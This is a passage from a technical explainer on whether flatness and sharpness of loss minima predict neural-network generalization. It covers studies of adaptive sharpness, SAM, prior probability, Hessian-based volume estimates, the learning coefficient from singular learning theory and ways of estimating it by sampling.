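Rescaling might explain some of these failures, since the older measures depend on the scale of the weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test, mostly on transformers, using adaptive sharpness, which rescaling cannot change. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training data. They looked for a correlation between sharpness and test error, and also for a weaker pattern in which the flattest networks are accurate even if some sharp ones are too.

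| Networks | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Image alterations, weight decay, dropout and similar settings | Correlation with test error near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Step size, length of training and other settings | No useful prediction on ImageNet; flatter versions did worse on unusual images |
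| 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | Random seed only | Correlation no higher than 0.04 |
| 200 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 | Step size, image alterations, SAM's radius | Strong correlation within groups, but 0.30 or −0.36 overall |
| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | The same | No strong positive correlation, and −0.68 for one version of the measure |

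Accuracy varied enough that a correlation could have shown up. Test errors in the first set ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The BERT networks did about equally well on ordinary sentences but very differently on sentences designed to expose shortcuts, and sharpness did not predict which networks would fail. The weaker pattern did not appear consistently either. Some vision transformers pretrained on a larger image collection were much more accurate than the others but at least as sharp.

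Adaptive sharpness tracked the step size more closely than it tracked accuracy. In both the CIFAR-10 networks and the CLIP models, larger steps led to flatter solutions, but their effect on accuracy depends on the task. Larger steps can help a convolutional network that starts from random weights. In CLIP, they move the weights further from a pretrained model that already handles unusual images well, so the flatter versions were worse at recognizing sketches and other unfamiliar pictures. A study that varies the step size will therefore find that flatter solutions are more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second.

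The convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 also show that mixing groups can hide a relationship between sharpness and test error. Among networks trained with the same image alterations, the sharper ones had higher test errors. This pattern disappeared when all 200 networks were ranked together, because the alterations changed accuracy in a way that sharpness did not reflect.

A model simple enough to solve by hand shows why no single measure could work everywhere. Its output is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ. For suitably scaled data and steps, Andriushchenko and colleagues show that average-case adaptive sharpness is proportional to the sum |β₁| + |β₂| + …, and worst-case adaptive sharpness to the largest |βᵢ|. For the coefficients (3, 0), the sum and the largest value are both 3. For (2, 2), the sum is 4 and the largest value is 2, so (3, 0) is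 flatter by the average-case measure and (2, 2) is flatter by the worst-case measure.

The measure that best predicts accuracy depends on the data. The average-case measure is better when only a few inputs matter, because it favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients, while the worst-case measure is better when all inputs matter about equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a task in which 90% of the true coefficients were zero, and the average-case measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with the test loss. Choosing that measure required knowing what the correct solution looked like, which nobody knows for a large network trained on photographs or text.

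### Lowering sharpness on purpose

One can make networks flatter and see whether their accuracy on new data improves, rather than look for a correlation between the two. Foret and colleagues designed sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to make networks flatter, and found that it reduced test error in nearly every comparison they made.

| Task | Network | Error with standard training | Error with SAM |
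|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100, similar photographs in 100 classes | WideResNet | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuning a pretrained network | EfficientNet-L2 | 11.8% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10 with 80% of training labels randomly changed | ResNet-32 | 73.8% | 22.1% |

SAM's gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 do not come from extra computation. SAM needs two gradients per step, so Foret and colleagues also ran standard training for twice as many passes over the data and reported the better of its two results. SAM lowered curvature too. In one classifier without batch normalization, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 1 after SAM and about 24 after standard training.

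Flatness is one possible reason for the gains, but a training method changes many things at once. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) separated flatness from SAM's other effects in a problem simple enough for proofs. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and sharpness is measured by the trace of the Hessian. The experiments use a version of SAM that processes one example per step and in theory lowers the trace.

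| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM find one that generalizes? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes, given enough training examples | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Biases and simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

Biases matter because they let a network memorize. The possible inputs are the corners of a d-dimensional cube, and a flat cut can separate any corner from all the others. A neuron with a bias can make such a cut, so it can respond to only one training example. A network with one such neuron per example can give the right answer on all its training data and 0 everywhere else. Without a bias, a neuron's cut must pass through the centre of the cube, so it cannot isolate a single corner.

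The memorizing network is as flat as any solution can be. For a perfect fit with mean squared error, the trace is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient. Wen and colleagues prove that when the network has biases, this squared length is at least 2√(d + 1) for every training example. For d = 30, the lowest possible trace is therefore 4√31, or about 22.3. The memorizing network reaches this value, and so does a network with four active neurons that has learned the rule and makes no errors.

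Wen and colleagues then trained networks with 30 inputs on 100 examples. In the network with biases, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but it generalized much worse. With simplified layer normalization, which divides the hidden signals by their overall length, SAM found a solution that generalized almost perfectly. Some memorizing solutions are just as flat, with the same lowest possible trace, so something other than the trace must have led SAM to the one that generalized.

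### When more accurate networks are sharper

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, tested several common ways to improve generalization, including SAM. For each of ten random seeds, every training method started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. The table shows average results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Augmentation means training on randomly rotated and cropped images. The last column gives relative flatness, which, despite its name, is higher for sharper solutions.

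| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.0% | 100% | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 4,971 |

The flattest networks were the least accurate, and SAM made networks more accurate but sharper by this measure. Another measure, the Fisher–Rao norm, ranked the networks in the same order. These results need not contradict those of Foret and colleagues, who measured the top eigenvalue in a different kind of network.

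Part of the difference probably comes from how far each network got in training. Augmentation keeps changing the images, which makes it harder to train a network to full confidence, and higher confidence alone makes a classifier look flatter. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping every run at the same loss, while Mason-Williams and colleagues gave every run the same number of passes through the training data. The problem affects the comparison between standard training and SAM less because both fit all the training images, although their confidence could still differ.

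Mason-Williams and colleagues offer another explanation, that sharpness reflects how complex the learned function is. They trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles and moved the circles closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap between the circles narrowed. So a tight boundary between classes can make a solution sharp, whether the boundary is correct or comes from memorized errors.

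Memorized errors did raise sharpness in their experiments. When they replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, relative flatness, which is higher for sharper minima, rose from 34 to 47, measured on the original labels. A researcher who varied only the share of random labels would conclude that sharp solutions generalize badly. But augmentation raised the same measure more than eightyfold and improved accuracy, so varying only augmentation would lead to the opposite conclusion.

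Their results do not support a general preference for sharpness either. With a small SAM radius of 0.0025, networks were both flatter and slightly more accurate than with standard training. Accuracy peaked at 83.5% with a radius of 0.25 and fell to 62.9% with a radius of 0.5, where the Fisher–Rao norm was highest. On TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset, SAM made a pretrained network slightly flatter and raised its accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%.

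### Flatness and prior probability

Zhang and colleagues suggest that flatness predicts accuracy only when it happens to track something else: the prior probability P(f), the chance that randomly drawn weights compute the function f. A simple bound explains why P(f) might matter. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, every function that fits them all has an error of at most

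(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 500 examples and δ = 0.05, a function with prior probability P(f) = 10^−50 has an error of at most about 24%. The bound weakens as P(f) falls.

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether flatness tracks P(f) in a system small enough to measure P(f) directly. The inputs are the 128 possible strings of seven bits, and the output is a single bit, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions. They drew random weights 10^8 times for a network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons and counted how often each function appeared. They also trained the network with SGD on all 128 inputs and measured the flatness of the 1,000 functions that training found most often.

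Functions with a higher prior probability were generally flatter. The flattest were the two constant functions, which give the same output for every input and have the highest prior probability. The correlation was good but not perfect, and it was measured only for fairly common functions, since random sampling can't measure the probability of a function that almost never appears. It also doesn't directly test whether flatness predicts accuracy on new data, because training used every possible input and left none to test.

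To study accuracy, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 500 images, and cars from cats, using 5,000. They added varying numbers of wrongly labelled images, up to the number of correctly labelled ones. The networks still learned all the correct examples, but the more wrong labels they had to learn, the worse they did on new images.

The prior probabilities P(f) are far too small to measure by random sampling, so Zhang and colleagues estimated them with Gaussian processes, which describe the outputs of randomly initialized networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers. With ordinary SGD, both flatness and log P(f) correlated with accuracy, but the points for flatness were much more scattered.

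Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Adam and with Entropy-SGD, which explicitly favours flat solutions. The small networks' accuracy and its correlation with log P(f) hardly changed, but its correlation with flatness broke down. The correlation with flatness also broke down when they measured flatness by Hessian eigenvalues or trained for longer. Switching to Adam weakened this correlation less in a larger network, ResNet-50.

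The comparison favours prior probability in one respect, because the estimate of P(f) uses the network's answers on the test images, while the sharpness measure uses only training data. The wrong labels also produce an unusually wide range of accuracies, and Jiang and colleagues warn that conclusions from such artificial sets of networks may not carry over to ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues' result is strong evidence that P(f) can distinguish good functions from very bad ones, but weaker evidence that it can rank well-trained networks whose accuracies differ by a percentage point.

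They also interrupted training to rescale a small network's weights by a factor of 5.9, after it had labelled all 500 of its training digits correctly for about 500 passes. The network's sharpness jumped, but its function and prior probability stayed the same at first. The steep slopes at the new point then made the next few SGD steps so large that they changed the function and brought back training errors. The network soon returned to almost the same function and became flat again.

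This supports the view that SGD seldom stays at very lopsided points like those Dinh and colleagues constructed. It also shows that flatness can vary greatly among weights that compute the same function. P(f) covers all the weights that compute f, while sharpness is measured around only one of them. Functions with more volume tend to be flatter, but the flatness of a single trained network can be a poor guide to its function's volume.

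### From accuracy to volume

Because flatness, volume and accuracy are only loosely related, a correlation between two of them says little about the third. Suppose flatness has an ordinary linear correlation of a with log volume, and log volume has a correlation of b with accuracy. The correlation between flatness and accuracy can then be anything from

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) to ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

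If a and b are both 0.7, this range runs from −0.02 to 1. Flatness could therefore be a fairly good guide to volume, and volume to accuracy, even if flatness did not predict accuracy at all. By the same formula, flatness could predict accuracy well in a set of networks where volume did not. The weak correlations that Andriushchenko and colleagues found are thus compatible with the volume hypothesis, and stronger ones would not have confirmed it.

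Directly correlating volume with accuracy would be more informative. Ordinary training usually finds networks that generalize, so if it favours large volumes, those networks should have larger volumes than networks that fit the same data but generalize badly. Zhang and colleagues' results agree with this prediction, and the opposite result would have counted against the volume hypothesis. The comparison has to keep the training data fixed, because adding data can shrink the low-loss region while improving accuracy, as it did in Fan and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits.

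Even then, a network's accuracy does not measure how likely training is to find it. Many studies vary the training procedure to produce networks to compare, so their samples do not show how often any one procedure reaches each solution. The 50 BERT networks come closer because they differed only in random seed, but 50 runs are too few to estimate how often training so large a model produces each function. In the seven-bit system, SGD found some functions repeatedly, so their frequencies can be compared directly with their prior probabilities.

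## How to turn curvature into volume

Drawing random weights and counting how often each function appears works only for tiny networks, such as the one with seven-bit inputs. For larger networks, the simplest way to estimate volume starts from the Hessian. This method is exact when the loss is a parabola in every direction.

### The determinant formula

Near a minimum whose N curvatures λ₁, …, λ_N are all positive, a step with components s₁, …, s_N along the eigenvectors raises the loss by ½(λ₁s₁² + … + λ_N s_N²). The points where this rise is at most ε form an ellipsoid, which reaches a distance of √(2ε/λᵢ) from its centre along the i-th eigenvector. Stretching a ball of radius 1 by these distances produces the ellipsoid, so its volume is the ball's volume V_N times the product of the distances:

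volume = V_N · (2ε)^(N/2) / √(λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λ_N).

The product under the root is the determinant of the Hessian. V_N and ε are the same for all minima of one network, so which minimum has the larger region depends only on the determinant.

The trace can rank minima differently from volume. With ε = 0.005, a minimum with eigenvalues 1 and 1 has a circular low-loss region of radius 0.1, and a minimum with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 has an elliptical one with semi-axes of 0.01 and 1. Both regions have an area of 0.0314, but the traces are 2 and 100.01. A minimum with eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01 also has a trace of 2, but its region has about seven times the area of the circle.

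The trace is a poor measure of volume because it adds the curvatures, while volume depends on their product. Raising an eigenvalue from 1,000 to 1,001 shrinks the volume by 0.05%. Raising one from 0.001 to 1.001 adds the same amount to the trace but divides the volume by about 32. The top eigenvalue is an even poorer measure, since it depends only on the curvature in the steepest direction.

If no eigenvalue is negative, a low trace guarantees some volume, because for a given trace the determinant is largest, and the volume smallest, when all eigenvalues are equal. A high trace puts no upper limit on the volume, because one steep direction can account for the whole trace, leaving the others flat.

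Small differences in width compound over many directions. Dividing every eigenvalue by four doubles the width in each of the N directions, which multiplies the volume by 2^N. With a million weights, widening the region by just 1% in every direction multiplies its volume by 10^4,321. Similarly, if every estimated eigenvalue is 1% too high, the calculated volume is too small by a factor of about 10^2,161. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm of the volume, which is a constant minus half the sum of ln λᵢ. Even then, a small systematic error in the eigenvalues can shift the result by more than the difference between two minima.

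### When an eigenvalue is zero

A single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero and the calculated volume infinite. Sometimes the volume is infinite, as it is for the strip around the curve xy = 1 in the two-weight loss ½(xy − 1)². In other cases the formula is wrong. The loss x⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, but the region where it stays below 0.0001 runs only from −0.1 to 0.1.

The two-weight loss also has this problem. At (1, 1), the curvature is zero in the direction (1, −1). A straight line in that direction passes through the points (1 + t, 1 − t), where the loss is t⁴/2. The curve of minima bends away from this line, so the loss rises slowly at first and then steeply.

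Leaving out the zero eigenvalues avoids an infinite volume, but it makes minima with different numbers of zeros incomparable, because an area, for example, can't be ranked against a length. With ε = 0.005, eigenvalues of 1 and 1 give an area of 0.0314, while eigenvalues of 1 and 0 give a width of 0.2. Measuring the weights in units a tenth as large changes these numbers to 3.14 and 2, which reverses their order.

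### Weighting volume by a prior

A better repair counts only the part of a region that the weights could plausibly occupy. The bell-curve prior that corresponds to weight decay of strength γ does this by adding γ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. If hᵢ is the curvature of the loss without weight decay, the approximate evidence that Smith and Le use contains the product of

√(γ / (hᵢ + γ))

over all directions. This product is the Occam factor, named after Occam's razor, the principle that the simpler of two equally good explanations is preferable. Smith and Le trace this kind of model comparison for neural networks to MacKay's work in 1992.

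The Occam factor is roughly the fraction of the prior's range that still fits the data. A direction with zero curvature contributes a factor of 1, because the data don't constrain it, while one with hᵢ = 99γ contributes 1/10. Infinities cannot arise, and rescaling the weights changes nothing as long as the prior is rescaled with them. Away from a minimum, negative curvatures could push a factor above 1, which is impossible for a fraction of the prior's range. Smith and Le therefore propose counting only eigenvalues of at least γ in the full Hessian, which includes weight decay.

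One test of the Bayesian evidence used a linear classifier with 784 weights and one bias, trained on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. With random labels and weak weight decay, the classifier memorized every label. But at every strength of weight decay, the evidence, calculated from the training data alone, favoured a model that assigned equal probability to both digits. With the true labels, the evidence could favour the classifier, and it peaked at the same strength of weight decay that gave the lowest loss on new images.

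This is good support for the formula in a linear classifier with weight decay. The formula suits that model because its loss has a single minimum, where the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues. Smith and Le acknowledge that a deep network's Hessian is too large to compute and that swapping hidden neurons creates many equivalent minima. For example, a layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 10^158 ways.

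Another objection is that the choice of γ may determine the result. Suppose minimum A has 100 curvatures of 1, minimum B has 200 curvatures of 0.01, and all their other curvatures are zero.

| γ | Occam factor of A | Occam factor of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10^−100 | 10^−30 |
| 0.0001 | 10^−200 | 10^−200 |
| 0.000001 | 10^−300 | 10^−400 |

B's volume is 70 orders of magnitude larger than the other minimum's at the top of the table and 100 orders smaller at the bottom, though neither minimum has changed. The comparison depends in the same way on the small constant that is sometimes added to every eigenvalue merely to make the determinant nonzero. Taking γ from the spread of the initial weights at least gives it a meaning, since the volume then describes where training starts. But the result still depends heavily on γ, because the spectra of language models have no gap between curved and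 flat directions.

The prior also does not correct the assumption that the loss is a parabola. With γ = 0.01, the prior has a standard deviation of 1/√γ = 10, and the Occam factor treats the loss in the two-weight example as constant over that whole range in the direction (1, −1). But the loss is 1,250 at ten units along that direction. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) accept the determinant approach for mild degeneracy, but regard the logarithm of the determinant as ill-defined for neural networks in general.

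### The learning coefficient

As γ shrinks in the table, A's Occam factor falls in proportion to γ^50 and B's in proportion to γ^100. Each exponent is half the number of curved directions, so for small enough γ, A has the larger Occam factor, whatever the curvatures are. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses such an exponent as its central quantity and extends it to losses that are not parabolas.

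Its starting point is a bounded part of weight space, such as a small ball around a trained network. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the main result for the volume V(ε) of the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^k · (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1).

The exponent k is the learning coefficient, which is always a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number, usually 1, and the logarithm disappears when m is 1. The constant c contains all the remaining factors. When k is lower, the volume shrinks more slowly as the threshold tightens, so more weights remain nearly optimal.

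Five small losses show how the exponent arises.

| Loss | Where measured | Volume | At ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.0001 | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | whole line | 2ε^(1/2) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| x⁴ | whole line | 2ε^(1/4) | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| x² + y² | whole plane | πε | 0.0314 | 0.000314 | 1 |
| x²y² | x and y from −1 to 1 | 4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2, with m = 2 |
| ½(xy − 1)² | x from ½ to 2 | 2√(2ε) · ln 4 | 0.39 | 0.039 | 1/2 |

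The loss x²y² is zero on both axes, and the region where it is at most ε is a cross whose arms widen toward the origin. In the quadrant where x and y are positive, y ranges from 0 to 1 when x is below √ε, and from 0 to √ε/x when x is between √ε and 1. The area in that quadrant is √ε + √ε · ln(1/√ε), and multiplying it by four gives the formula in the table. The logarithm comes from the widening near the origin.

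For the two-weight loss ½(xy − 1)², the region with loss at most ε has height 2√(2ε)/x at each x. Integrating this height from x = ½ to x = 2 gives an area proportional to ε^½. The exponent is the same as for x² in one dimension because the minima form a smooth curve, and only the direction across the curve adds to it.

When all N curvatures are positive, k is N/2 and the constant c contains the determinant. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) sets the determinant formula beside the general law to show that it is a special case. If the loss curves in r directions and is constant in the rest, k is r/2. A direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power, independently of the other directions, adds only ¼ to k, so k distinguishes x⁴ from a truly flat direction, which the Hessian cannot do.

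The coefficient also has a meaning in bits. Specifying a region takes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the region's share of the ball, so halving a small threshold ε adds about k bits when m is 1. This connects the coefficient to the description-length argument of Hinton and van Camp and of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that models like neural networks have a two-part code whose excess length, for large amounts of data, depends on the learning coefficient.

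### Calculating the coefficient exactly

The general method is to find coordinates in which the loss becomes a product of powers. Suppose that near some point the loss is u₁^p₁ · u₂^p₂ · …, up to a nonzero factor, and that the change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by u₁^h₁ · u₂^h₂ · …. Then k is the smallest value of (hᵢ + 1)/pᵢ among the variables with positive pᵢ, and the multiplicity m is the number of variables that attain it.

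The loss x²y² needs no change of coordinates. Both variables give (0 + 1)/2, so k is ½, and the tie produces the logarithm. For x² + y², polar coordinates turn the loss into r² and multiply small areas by r, so k is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. For the two-weight loss, replacing the coordinate y with u = xy − 1 turns the loss into ½u², so k is ½.

Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates always exist for analytic losses, which are those that a power series describes near every point, but finding the coordinates is generally impractical. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara give the first algorithm that finds k exactly for every polynomial loss with two weights. They applied it to networks that use the same weights in several layers and found that adding layers can lower k, so a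 deeper network can be simpler by this measure.

For larger networks, exact values of k are known only in special cases. Graziani (2026) proves in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* that, at certain points in networks with polynomial activation functions, k is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the symmetry group. The same formula gives the correct value for the two-weight example, which has one dimension of rescaling: (2 − 1)/2 = ½.

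Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive a similar formula for networks with one hidden layer that squares its signals. For K hidden neurons, d inputs and p outputs, a typical solution of a network that is not too wide has

k = K(d + p − 1)/2.

Each neuron has d + p weights, and rescaling makes one of them redundant. With 4 neurons, 10 inputs and 5 outputs, the network has 60 weights and the coefficient k is 28. If a solution needs only three distinct neurons, k falls to 21 under similar conditions. Unused parts of a network lower k because their weights can vary without affecting the output.

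*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds on the coefficients, which hold for any analytic activation function. ReLU is not analytic because it has a kink at zero, so the general theorems do not automatically cover it, although Aoyagi has derived a coefficient for some ReLU networks.

The coefficient k also depends on the data. The network that predicts w₁ + w₂ on its only training example has a line of perfect solutions, so k is ½. Adding a second example, on which it predicts w₁ − w₂, reduces the line to a point and raises k to 1. Watanabe defines k by the loss on unlimited data from the same source, not by the training loss. If a network has more weights than training examples, its training loss may have many flat directions that more data would remove.

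### Why a change of coordinates leaves the coefficient alone

Lau and colleagues prove that k stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates whose inverse is also smooth. Within a small ball, such a change multiplies each piece of volume by a factor between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂. The new volume is therefore between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε) at every threshold ε. Both bounds shrink like ε^k, so the new volume does too.

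The proof covers rescaling, including the extreme cases. Rescaling the digit classifier by 1% multiplied the volume of a small box by about 10^334, but that factor is the same at every threshold, so it changes c but not k. Lau and colleagues stress that the invariance holds only in the limit and the volume is not invariant at any fixed ε.

Changes that are not smoothly invertible can alter k. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 and the output

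w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, where the model computes the lookup table, the squared error grows like w¹⁶, so k is 1/16. Near w = 1, where it computes the simple function, the error grows like (1 − w)² and k is ½. The lookup table has the lower coefficient. If v = w⁸ were the weight instead, both functions would have a coefficient of ½. The two versions can compute the same functions, but w = v^(1/8) is infinitely steep at zero, so the invariance proof does not apply.

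A low coefficient thus means a solution is easy for a particular model to specify, but the solution may not be simple in any other sense. Lau and colleagues call their example contrived because the weights of a real network do more than blend two ready-made functions. They think the coefficient may have a more general meaning for neural networks, but they have no proof.

### What the exponent leaves out

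Using k alone gives invariance but discards c, which contains all the information about how steep the curved directions are. Two minima with 1,000 curved directions each both have k = 500, even if every curvature is 1 at the first and 4 at the second. In that case, the cross-section of the first region is 2^1000 times as large as that of the second at every threshold.

The constant can also outweigh a difference in k. The loss 10^8 · x⁴ has a coefficient of ¼ and the loss x² has one of ½, so the fourth-power loss has the wider region for small enough ε, but only below ε = 10^−8. At a threshold of 0.01, its region is 0.0063 wide, while that of x² is 0.2 wide. Similarly, minimum A has a lower coefficient than minimum B (50 against 100), but its Occam factor was much smaller at γ = 0.01.

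The theory does not determine how small ε must be before the exponent dominates. Calculating the volume of a region at a realistic threshold requires both c and k, and nobody knows either exactly for a large network.

### More data favour the lower coefficient

The exponent matters most in Bayesian learning, where a solution's share of the posterior depends on how much nearby weight space fits the data. Levine gives Watanabe's formula for n training examples:

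−ln(evidence) = nL + k ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + remainder.

Here L is the average loss at the best weights, and the remainder does not grow with n. The formula also holds for the neighbourhood of a single solution, with its own k. Cullen and colleagues note that if two solutions a and b have the same loss, the term (k_a − k_b) ln n dominates the gap between them. The solution with the lower k is favoured by a factor of about n^(difference in k), so if the two values of k differ by 5, each tenfold increase in data multiplies that factor by 100,000.

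The table of Occam factors already includes this effect. Smith and Le sum the loss over all n training examples, so the curvatures grow in proportion to n. Multiplying the amount of data by 100 then has the same effect as dividing γ by 100, and A, with its lower coefficient, overtakes B.

A lower coefficient can outweigh a higher loss only up to a certain number of examples, because nL grows faster than k ln n. Suppose that a simple solution has a coefficient lower by 5 than a more complex one, but an average loss higher by 0.01. With 1,000 examples, the k ln n term favors the simple solution by 5 × 6.9 = 34.5 and the nL term favors the complex one by 10, so the simple solution dominates the posterior. With 10,000 examples, the differences are 46 and 100, so the complex solution dominates. The two differences are equal at around 4,200 examples, which is where the change occurs if the remainders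 are equal.

The remainders are seldom equal, and in a large network they can be very large. With 60,000 examples, ln n is 11, so lowering k by 1 gives an advantage of 11. When all the curvatures are positive, the remainder includes half the sum of ln λᵢ, so with a million curved directions, an average difference of 0.002% in the curvatures can cancel that advantage. The theorem favoring the lower coefficient applies in the limit of unlimited data, but many networks are trained on datasets that are small compared with their number of weights.

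Cullen and colleagues apply the formula to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later, often abruptly. They argue that the memorizing solution has a higher coefficient than the general one, so the posterior favours the general solution. Because the number of examples stays fixed during training, they leave the timing of the switch to the training dynamics. Levine likewise says that the formula is exact for Bayesian learning, but that whether gradient descent follows it is an open question. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue that SGD settles locally into a modified version of the posterior.

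### Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

We can estimate k without computing the volume. Suppose we sample weights near a minimum with probability proportional to e^(−tK), where K is the rise in loss above the minimum and t is a large number. If the volume within a rise of ε grows like ε^k, the sampled rises follow a gamma distribution with mean k/t, so multiplying their average by t gives k. For the loss x², the sampled weights follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2t), so the average rise is 1/(2t) and the estimate is ½, the correct value.

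Lau and colleagues turned this into a method for large networks, with t = n/ln n:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples and take a small step that combines a move downhill, a pull back towards w* and random noise.
3. Repeat many times, and record the loss after an initial settling period.
4. Subtract the loss at w* from the average recorded loss, and multiply by n/ln n.

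With 60,000 examples, n/ln n is about 5,450, so an average rise of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 55. The sampling procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), and each step takes about as much computation as a step of SGD.

Deep linear networks, which have many layers but no activation functions, can be used to check estimates of the coefficient, because Aoyagi calculated the true values in 2024. Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched those values in networks with up to 100 million weights. For the image classifier ResNet-18 the true value is unknown, so they could only compare estimates. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated coefficient and raised test accuracy. Step size and batch size also affect ordinary sharpness, so the result does not show that the coefficient predicts test accuracy better than sharpness does.

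The match with theory was partly luck. Lau and colleagues compared their estimates for randomly generated networks with the lowest coefficient possible for the function, but a particular network's coefficient can be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran a stricter test of five samplers, using generated linear networks whose individual coefficients they could calculate. SGLD came close to the right average only at step sizes where a significant fraction of runs broke down. It also consistently underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate points. RMSProp-SGLD, a variant with a separate step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of settings. When its steps were too large, it failed conspicuously, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number.

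No theorem guarantees that any of these samplers works. The usual proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. For a linear network with several layers, the loss is a polynomial whose degree is twice the number of layers, so the gradient grows faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the samplers' success near a solution an open theoretical problem.

Even a perfect sampler measures the loss at a finite scale. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates what such a sampler would return for the loss x²y², whose coefficient is ½. With t = 10,000 and a pull towards the starting point that confines the weights to a radius of about 2, it would return 0.43. The error shrinks only with the logarithm of t, so by Cai's formula, reaching 0.49 at the same radius would take a t of about 10^41.

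The coefficient is attractive because rescaling a network doesn't change it, but rescaling may change an estimate made at a finite scale. The estimate depends on a chosen radius, and the sampler's pull towards w* depends on ordinary distance in weight space. Rescaling therefore changes how far the sampler can move each weight relative to its size.

The estimate also depends on which reference loss is subtracted. A network in the middle of training is not at a minimum, so the sampler may find lower losses nearby. In five small networks trained on handwritten digits, Cai found an average estimate of −3,161 after the first pass through the data, although the coefficient cannot be negative. After 40 passes the estimate was 117, 253 or 503, depending on whether the reference was the lowest loss on the sampling path, the loss at the current weights or the lowest loss found near the fully trained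 network. Between passes 40 and 100, the estimate rose when the reference was the loss at the current weights and fell when it was either of the other two.

Using the variance of the sampled losses avoids this choice. The gamma distribution has a variance of k/t², so t² times the variance also estimates k, and subtracting a constant from every loss does not change the variance. However, small batches add noise, which made up 77.5% of the measured variance after 40 passes. Cai removes this noise by evaluating the loss on several batches at the same weights, but the corrected result still depends on the radius, and Cai does not present it as the true coefficient. Scherlis and Belrose instead estimate the local volume directly, which needs far fewer samples and no pull towards the starting point.

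## How to estimate volume around a trained network

One can estimate the volume of a low-loss region without the Hessian, using only evaluations of the loss, by measuring how far the region extends from the trained weights in random directions. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* to compare networks that generalize with networks that do not. The method works at any loss threshold, whereas the learning coefficient describes the limit of very small thresholds.

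### Measuring distances in random directions

For a network with N weights, the procedure is:

1. Start at the trained weights w and choose a threshold. Huang and colleagues used a loss of 0.1.
2. Draw a random direction u of length one, with all directions equally likely.
3. Find the radius r, which is how far one can move along u before the loss reaches the threshold.
4. Repeat for many directions, average r^N, and multiply by V_N, the volume of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions.

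The power N appears because a narrow cone of length r has a volume proportional to r^N, just as a slice of a circle has an area proportional to r². Huang and colleagues used 3,000 directions.

Bisection finds the radius quickly. It starts with one distance where the loss is below the threshold and another where it is above, evaluates the loss halfway between them, and keeps the half that contains the crossing. Twenty evaluations narrow the interval by a factor of a million. However, if the loss crosses the threshold several times, bisection may return a later crossing instead of the first. Fan and colleagues instead checked about 100 distances along each direction. Some of their networks got identical volume estimates, probably because the steps were too coarse.

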